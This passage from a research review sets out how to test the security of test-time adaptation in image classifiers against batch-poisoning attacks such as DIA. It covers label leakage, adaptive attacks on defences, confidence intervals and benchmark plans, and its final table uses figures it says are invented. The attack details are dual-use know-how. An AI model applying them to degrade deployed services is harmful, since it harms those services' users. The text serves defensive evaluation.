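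Researchers usually test one corruption at a time, so every image in a batch has the same kind of damage. This helps adaptation because the batch statistics describe a single condition. A real service may receive foggy, dark and blurred images together, and their shared statistics may suit none of them well. None of the four studies reports in its main results how an attack performs on such a mixture.

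Attack results also vary between corruptions, and the pattern differs between benchmarks. Defocus blur was the easiest corruption for Wu and colleagues' targeted attack on TeBN on ImageNet-C, but it was among the harder ones on CIFAR-10-C. With 20 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded in 44 per cent of trials with defocus blur and 76 per cent with impulse noise, the easiest corruption. Because defocus blur ranks so differently on two artificial benchmarks, an average over 15 corruptions is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on images from a camera in the field.

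Natural shifts change what a picture shows as well as its quality. Photographs from a new region may contain unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and viewpoints. In the study of CLIP described earlier, adapting normalisation layers helped much less with such shifts than with image corruptions. Where recomputing the statistics helps little, an operator could return to fixed statistics and prevent attacks that exploit the recomputation, with little loss of accuracy. The main results of all four attack studies come from artificial corruptions, so they don't show how much damage an attacker could do under natural shifts.

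Su and colleagues come closest to testing a continually changing environment, because their models adapt to one corruption after another. In their results for CoTTA, a method designed for changing conditions, attacks added more error on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-10-C, no attack added more than 1.88 percentage points when the malicious images arrived at a steady rate, or more than 4.68 when they arrived in bursts. On ImageNet-C, a simple attack that maximises cross-entropy on the attacker's own images raised CoTTA's error from 63.02 to 68.83 per cent at a steady rate, and from 62.51 to 72.39 per cent in bursts.

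Su and colleagues use only images at the highest corruption severity and change the type of corruption abruptly. Weather and light usually change gradually, and the mix of objects in view can change with them. Rifat and colleagues cite research on adaptation under gradual transitions and changing class frequencies, but they do not study attacks under either condition.

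## How should an adaptation method's security be tested on these benchmarks?

Scoring an attack requires true labels, which the attacker would not have, so a security test needs separate programs for attacking and scoring. The attack program should get only the information available to the assumed attacker, and only the scoring program should be able to read the labels. Published attacks don't always keep the labels from the attacker. For example, DIA's algorithm takes the labels of the whole batch as input, whatever the attacker's goal.

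An experimenter can check that an attack program uses no labels by running it twice with the same random seed, replacing every label with a random class in the second run. If the program uses no labels, both runs will produce identical malicious images. They must use the software's deterministic mode, because graphics processors sometimes add numbers in a varying order, which changes the last digits of the result.

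### Where labels leak into an attack

The swap test catches labels that the program reads while it runs. It misses labels that the experimenter used beforehand on the attacker's behalf.

An attack can use labels in its loss or, less obviously, in its choice of images. It uses labels if it perturbs only images that the model classifies correctly, or skips batches in which the model already misclassifies the victim's image. A program that fills each batch with equal numbers from every class also uses labels, and this makes the batch statistics steadier than random traffic would. ImageNet-C keeps its images in one folder per class, so a file path also reveals the label. If the program loads those folders in order, a batch of 200 contains only four classes.

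An evaluation can legitimately use labels to decide which images to count, because this doesn't help the attacker craft the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen drew the images that receive the trigger from distinct classes, which requires true labels. They probably also left out images from the target class, because without an attack the model gave the chosen images the target label only about 3 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10-C, where each class makes up a tenth of the images.

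Early stopping can leak labels too. An attack of 100 steps produces 100 sets of malicious images, and picking the set that caused the most errors requires labels. An attacker without labels can keep the last set, or the one that scored best on the attacker's own loss.

Label leaks through tuning are the hardest to spot, because the final program doesn't show them. Wu and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the stealth term in DIA and singled out 0.1, which kept both attack success and accuracy high. An attacker without labels could have measured the success of the targeted attack but not the accuracy. The same problem arises when an experimenter tries several step sizes and reports the one that caused the highest benign error.

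The remedy is to tune on labelled images that the attacker could own, then fix the settings before the main test. The four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich released besides the usual 15, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur, suit this purpose.

The attacker's images must also come from different photographs than the benign images. Su and colleagues keep the two sets apart, but separate files are not enough on these benchmarks, because every photograph appears in 75 corrupted versions. If an attacker practises on a foggy copy of a photograph and another user submits a snowy copy, the attacker has already seen most of that user's image. The experimenter should divide the photographs between attacker and users before applying any corruption.

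### A series of attackers

Testing a series of attackers that differ in one respect at a time shows where the damage comes from, whereas a single attack gives only one error rate and no way to explain it. All the attackers fill the same places in the same batches, 40 out of 200 in this example.

| Attacker | What fills the attacker's places | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
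| Harmless | Unaltered images | – | Baseline |
| Random noise | The same images, with each pixel moved up or down by 8/255 at random | Harmless | Damage from any change of that size |
| Predicted labels | Images optimised with DIA's loss and the model's own labels | Random noise | Benefit of optimising with guessed labels |
| Label-free loss | Images optimised with a loss such as FCA's | Predicted labels | Effect of a better loss with the same information |
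| True labels | Images optimised with DIA's loss and the correct labels | Predicted labels | Label gap |
| Label-free loss with true labels added | Images optimised with the same loss, using correct classes where it had used predictions | Label-free loss | Value of labels to the better loss |

The harmless attacker matters because the error without an attack depends on which images count as benign. Wu and colleagues report the error under attack and the increase, and subtracting the increase from the error under attack gives the baseline. For TeBN on CIFAR-100-C, the baseline is 36.62 per cent in the runs with 10 malicious samples, 38.55 with 20 and 34.52 with 40. TENT's baseline also rises and then falls, at 35.58, 37.73 and 33.31 per cent.

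The model and the corruptions should have been the same throughout. Each figure covers at least 120,000 benign predictions, far too many for chance to explain a four-point range. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who used one baseline for all three attacks could misjudge the damage by up to four points.

For attacks that begin by brightening every pixel, as FCA's printed algorithm does, uniformly brightened images should join random noise as a control.

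The test should also include a frozen model, because its benign error should be identical under every attacker. If that error changes, the runs differ in something other than the attack, as they apparently did in Iftee and colleagues' study of federated learning.

### Reporting the strongest attack

For each level of attacker knowledge, evaluators should report the highest benign error from any attack possible at that level, including attacks that need less knowledge, because an attacker can ignore extra information. If a label-free loss causes higher benign error than cross-entropy with true labels, they should report the label-free result for attackers both with and without labels.

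Without this rule, a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look safe, an impression Rifat and colleagues call "a false sense of robustness". DIA with predicted labels did this for TeBN on CIFAR-10-C.

Choosing the strongest attack for each batch can give the attacker information that only labels provide. Tests of evasion attacks often run several attacks on each image and count the image as misclassified if any of them works. Doing the same for each batch would require knowing which attack caused the most errors, which an attacker without labels can't see. Suppose two attacks do equal damage on average, and the damage from each varies independently between batches with a standard deviation of three points. Taking the more damaging result in every batch would raise the average damage by about 1.7 points, which no attacker without labels could achieve. The experimenter should choose one attack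 for each setting during tuning and then measure it on new batches.

### Other users' images and access to the model

Each optimised attack in the series needs four runs, because the attacker may or may not see the other users' images, and may have either the current model or only the initial one. The two controls, the harmless and noise attackers, use neither the images nor a model, so they need one run each. With four optimised attacks, a method such as TENT needs 18 runs in total.

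TeBN needs only ten of the 18, because its parameters never change. Running all 18 once is still a useful check on the code, since it would expose mismatches like those between Rifat and colleagues' white-box and grey-box results.

An attacker who can't see the other users' images has to substitute some of its own unaltered images during optimisation. Wu and colleagues suggest using pictures from the internet and minimising the average loss over many of them. Drawing a new random set at each step is better than using one fixed set, because malicious images tuned to a particular set may not work on any other. The experimenter should also try substitutes whose corruption differs from that of the other users' images, since an attacker may not know, for example, whether those users' cameras are in fog.

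In the true-label rows, the attacker now uses the stand-ins' labels, so a results table should show whose labels those rows refer to.

In the grey-box runs, the attacker starts from the public checkpoint. If the service returns class probabilities, the test should include an attacker who trains a surrogate on them, because in tests by Su and colleagues a surrogate gave the attacker most of the benefit of access to the current model. For cases where the architecture is also secret, Wu and colleagues propose optimising against several models at once, or against randomly altered inputs, so that the malicious images depend less on any one network.

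### Attacking the defence that the service runs

Before DIA, researchers had already learned to distrust test-time defences, which adapt a model during use to protect it against evasion attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined such defences. According to Wu and colleagues, these studies found that the defences improved robustness only a little.

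An attack on a model that changes in response to its inputs can fail simply because the attacker planned for a different model. In an *adaptive* test, the tester rules out this kind of failure by designing the attack for the defence in use.

DIA's usual shortcut, which leaves out the service's gradient step, shows the danger. On ImageNet-C with five malicious samples, targeted attacks on TENT succeeded in 75.73 per cent of trials when TENT took one gradient step per batch and 58.13 per cent when it took five. Success against TeBN, which takes no gradient steps, stayed at 80.80 per cent.

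Five gradient steps may protect the model, or the attack may have failed only because it didn't account for them. Wu and colleagues compared the shortcut with the full two-level attack only at TENT's default settings, so their results don't show which is true. They ran most of their defence experiments on TeBN because results on methods with a gradient step could overstate robustness. Anyone testing a method with a gradient step should run the two-level attack on at least some batches.

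The attack should account for every part of the defence: the changed normalisation, the sample filter, any parameter averaging and the gradient step.

- **Parts that block the gradient.** Medians do this, and so do filters that drop samples. The attacker can run the real defence forwards to get the predictions, then pretend on the way back that the median was a mean or that the filter kept the sample. The resulting gradient is wrong in detail but often points in a useful direction.
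- **Random parts.** CoTTA alters its images and restores some parameters at random. One draw gives a gradient that suits that draw, so the attacker should average over several.

The experimenter should then repeat the attack with images crafted on the undefended model. This takes little effort, and such images defeated MedBN in two separate studies. The repeat also tests for gradient masking, because images crafted without knowledge of a defence should not do more harm than images crafted against it. If they do, the adaptive attack was badly optimised.

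Another warning sign is a drop in damage, beyond what chance would explain, when the attacker has more steps, more malicious images or a looser perturbation limit. With no perturbation limit and enough malicious images, an attack on an undefended model should almost always succeed. In Wu and colleagues' tests on TeBN, targeted attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time with 64 malicious images in a batch of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 16 on ImageNet-C. An experimenter whose attack succeeds much less often at the same settings should look for a mistake in the code before testing any defence.

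### A network without batch normalisation

At least one network in the test should have no batch normalisation layers. If it uses group normalisation instead, for example, the mean and variance are computed within a single image, so an attacker can target only the gradient step.

The attacker must then simulate that step. If the service predicts before it updates, the attack cannot change any prediction in its own batch, so the benign error there must equal the baseline exactly. The experimenter has to look for damage in later batches, because the network would look perfectly safe on the attacked batch however badly its parameters had deteriorated.

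### Tuning the adaptation method

The operator has no labels either, so the tester must not use the test labels to choose the adaptation method's settings. Wu and colleagues kept the defaults published by earlier authors. The higher learning rate they tried on ImageNet-C weakened DIA but also lowered accuracy without an attack by about four percentage points on average. One setting can therefore change both the attack's effect and the accuracy without an attack, the two quantities the test is meant to compare.

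Picking the learning rate with the best test accuracy gives a baseline that no operator could count on reaching. Average entropy is a poor substitute for accuracy because TENT lowers entropy directly, and a model that gives every image the same class with complete certainty has zero entropy. It is more cautious to pick the learning rate using labelled source images with the four extra corruptions, if the operator still has those images. Experimenters can use the same data to set a defence's parameters, such as the weight on the training statistics.

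Some operators may prefer to adjust settings during use, based on the incoming images. The attacker's images then influence the settings as well as the model, so the test has to attack a system that makes these adjustments.

### How certain is a success rate?

In a targeted attack, each batch is one trial that either succeeds or fails. If the trials are independent, a success rate $\hat p$ over $n$ trials has an approximate 95 per cent interval of

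$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

DIA's success rate of 92.80 per cent against TeBN on CIFAR-10-C comes from 750 trials, so its confidence interval is about ±2 points. The ImageNet-C experiments had 375 trials, so their intervals are widest, at ±5 points, when the true rate is near 50 per cent.

Results for single corruptions are far less certain, because each comes from only 25 trials. The artificial-snow attack succeeded 64 per cent of the time, with an interval of about ±19 points. The fog version's success rate was 20 points higher, but the interval for that difference is about ±24 points, so we can't conclude from this experiment that fog works better than snow.

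The formula is unreliable near 0 and 100 per cent, and at exactly those values it gives an interval of zero width. DIA succeeded in all 25 trials with defocus blur, but an attack with a true success rate of 89 per cent would also do so about one time in 20.

### Why the trials are not independent

Benign error has a much larger sample behind it, but the sample is less informative than it looks. With 160 benign images in each of 750 batches, an experimenter has 120,000 predictions. Treating them as independent gives an error rate of 28 per cent an interval of only ±0.25 points. But all 160 images in a batch face the same malicious images and share the same statistics, so they tend to go wrong together. If $m$ images in a batch have a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the variance grows by a factor of

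$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If errors on 160 images in the same batch have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of their error rate is about 9 times what it would be if the errors were independent, so the confidence interval is three times as wide. The simplest solution is to compute one error rate per batch and treat the batch as the unit of analysis.

Batches are not independent either when they share an adapting model, as they do in Wu and colleagues' runs of TENT. An update that makes the model fragile in batch 10 may still affect batch 20. If results in consecutive batches have a correlation of $r$, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, $n$ batches are worth only about

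$$n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.5$, 750 batches are worth 250. DIA's success rate of 83.87 per cent against TENT would then have an interval of ±4.6 points where the simple formula gives ±2.6. The true correlation is unknown. A model that collapses early in a run is an even worse case, since hundreds of bad batches may then all follow from one event.

Results for different corruption types are also linked, because CIFAR-10-C applies all 15 types to the same 10,000 photographs. A photograph that is hard to classify therefore counts 15 times.

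Repeating the whole run with several random seeds solves all of these problems, because runs with different seeds do not share an adapting model. Each seed should change the order of the images, which photographs belong to the attacker and the starting point of the attack. The experimenter then computes one average per seed and bases the interval on how much these averages vary. The 95 per cent interval is about ±1.2 times the standard deviation of the averages with five seeds, roughly half the ±2.5 times with three. All the runs still draw on the same test photographs, so the interval doesn't cover how the result would change on a different collection.

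Every comparison between attackers should also be paired, with both facing the same benign images in the same order and starting from the same model. Suppose the error under each attack has a standard deviation of four points across batches, mostly because some batches are harder than others, and the two attacks' errors have a correlation of 0.9. With 50 batches, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the attacks is about ±0.5 points in a paired comparison and ±1.6 in an unpaired one. This matters for results such as those of Rifat and colleagues on CIFAR-100-C, where FCA and DIA are within half a point of each other.

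### A plan for CIFAR-10-C

Each corruption and severity has 10,000 images, which make 50 batches of 200. The plan below gives the attacker a fifth of every batch.

1. For each seed, randomly assign 2,000 photographs to the attacker and 8,000 to the other users. Each batch then has 40 of the first and 160 of the second. Keep the assignment for every corruption.
2. Tune the attacks and the adaptation method on the four extra corruptions, and fix all settings.
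3. Run the frozen model, TeBN, TENT and the method under test, then repeat the last two on a network without batch normalisation if they can run on one.
4. Run the harmless attacker and save every benign prediction. Then run the other attackers on the same batches, with a limit of 8/255 and again with no limit.
5. For methods that keep their updates, repeat the test with malicious images in the first 25 batches only. Errors in the last 25, compared with the harmless run, measure lasting damage.
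6. Restore the original model before each new corruption. In a separate run, let the updates carry over, to see whether damage accumulates.
7. Repeat everything with five seeds.

The full benchmark has 3,750 batches for each attacker and seed, so a 100-step attack sends 75 million images forwards and backwards through the network. An initial run of every attacker at severity 3 alone takes a fifth of the computation and shows which attacks are worth running at the other severities. Choosing attacks this way is part of tuning, so the final figures should come from new seeds.

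Targeted attacks can use the same batches, with one chosen image in each. The experimenter should also record how often that image receives the target label under the harmless attacker, because the attack's success rate is hard to interpret without this baseline.

### A smaller plan for ImageNet-C

Testing on ImageNet-C takes much more compute. With 5,000 photographs at severity 3, as Wu and colleagues used, each corruption has 25 batches and the whole test has 375. That is a tenth of the batches in the full CIFAR-10-C plan, but each image has 49 times as many pixels at the usual sizes, so an attack processes about five times as many pixels in total.

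Tests should save compute by running fewer combinations of attack and corruption. The harmless attacker, the strongest label-free attack and the strongest attack with true labels each need all 15 corruptions. Comparisons of attacker access can use one corruption from each group, such as Gaussian noise, defocus blur, fog and pixelation, for a total of 100 batches. Three seeds are a reasonable minimum, although the intervals will be wide.

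With only 25 trials per corruption, the experimenter can report an average over corruptions but should not rank them by targeted success, because the uncertainty for each can be up to 20 points either way. Using all 50,000 photographs for one corruption would give 250 trials and reduce the uncertainty to about six points.

### What the results might look like

All the numbers in the following table are invented to illustrate the format. They show how many percentage points each attacker adds to TENT's benign error on CIFAR-10-C, compared with the harmless attacker, with 95 per cent intervals over five seeds. In the two right-hand columns, "true labels" means the labels of the attacker's own images.

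| Attacker (illustrative figures) | Sees other images, current model | Sees other images, initial model | Own images only, current model | Own images only, initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.2 ± 0.2 | same run | same run | same run |
| Cross-entropy, predicted labels | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| Label-free loss | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 15.9 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 1.1 | 6.7 ± 1.2 |
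| Cross-entropy, true labels | 13.4 ± 0.7 | 11.8 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 0.9 | 3.6 ± 0.9 |
| Label-free loss with true labels added | 18.5 ± 0.8 | 16.6 ± 0.9 | 9.1 ± 1.1 | 6.9 ± 1.2 |
| Strongest without true labels | 17.6 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Strongest with true labels | 18.5 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 6.9 |

In this invented case, an experimenter who stopped at predicted labels would have found one point of damage and passed the method. The first column also shows why the label-free loss should also be tested with true labels. True labels add 12.4 points of damage when the attacker uses cross-entropy but only 0.9 with the better, label-free loss, so testing cross-entropy alone would overstate how much they help the attacker. The intervals for the label-free loss with and without true labels overlap, so the experimenter should report the paired difference with its own interval, which might be 0.9 ± 0.3.

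An operator worried about a malicious insider would use the first column. If the attacker is an ordinary customer with a public checkpoint, the relevant figure is the 6.9 points at the bottom right, because such a customer has the labels of their own images.
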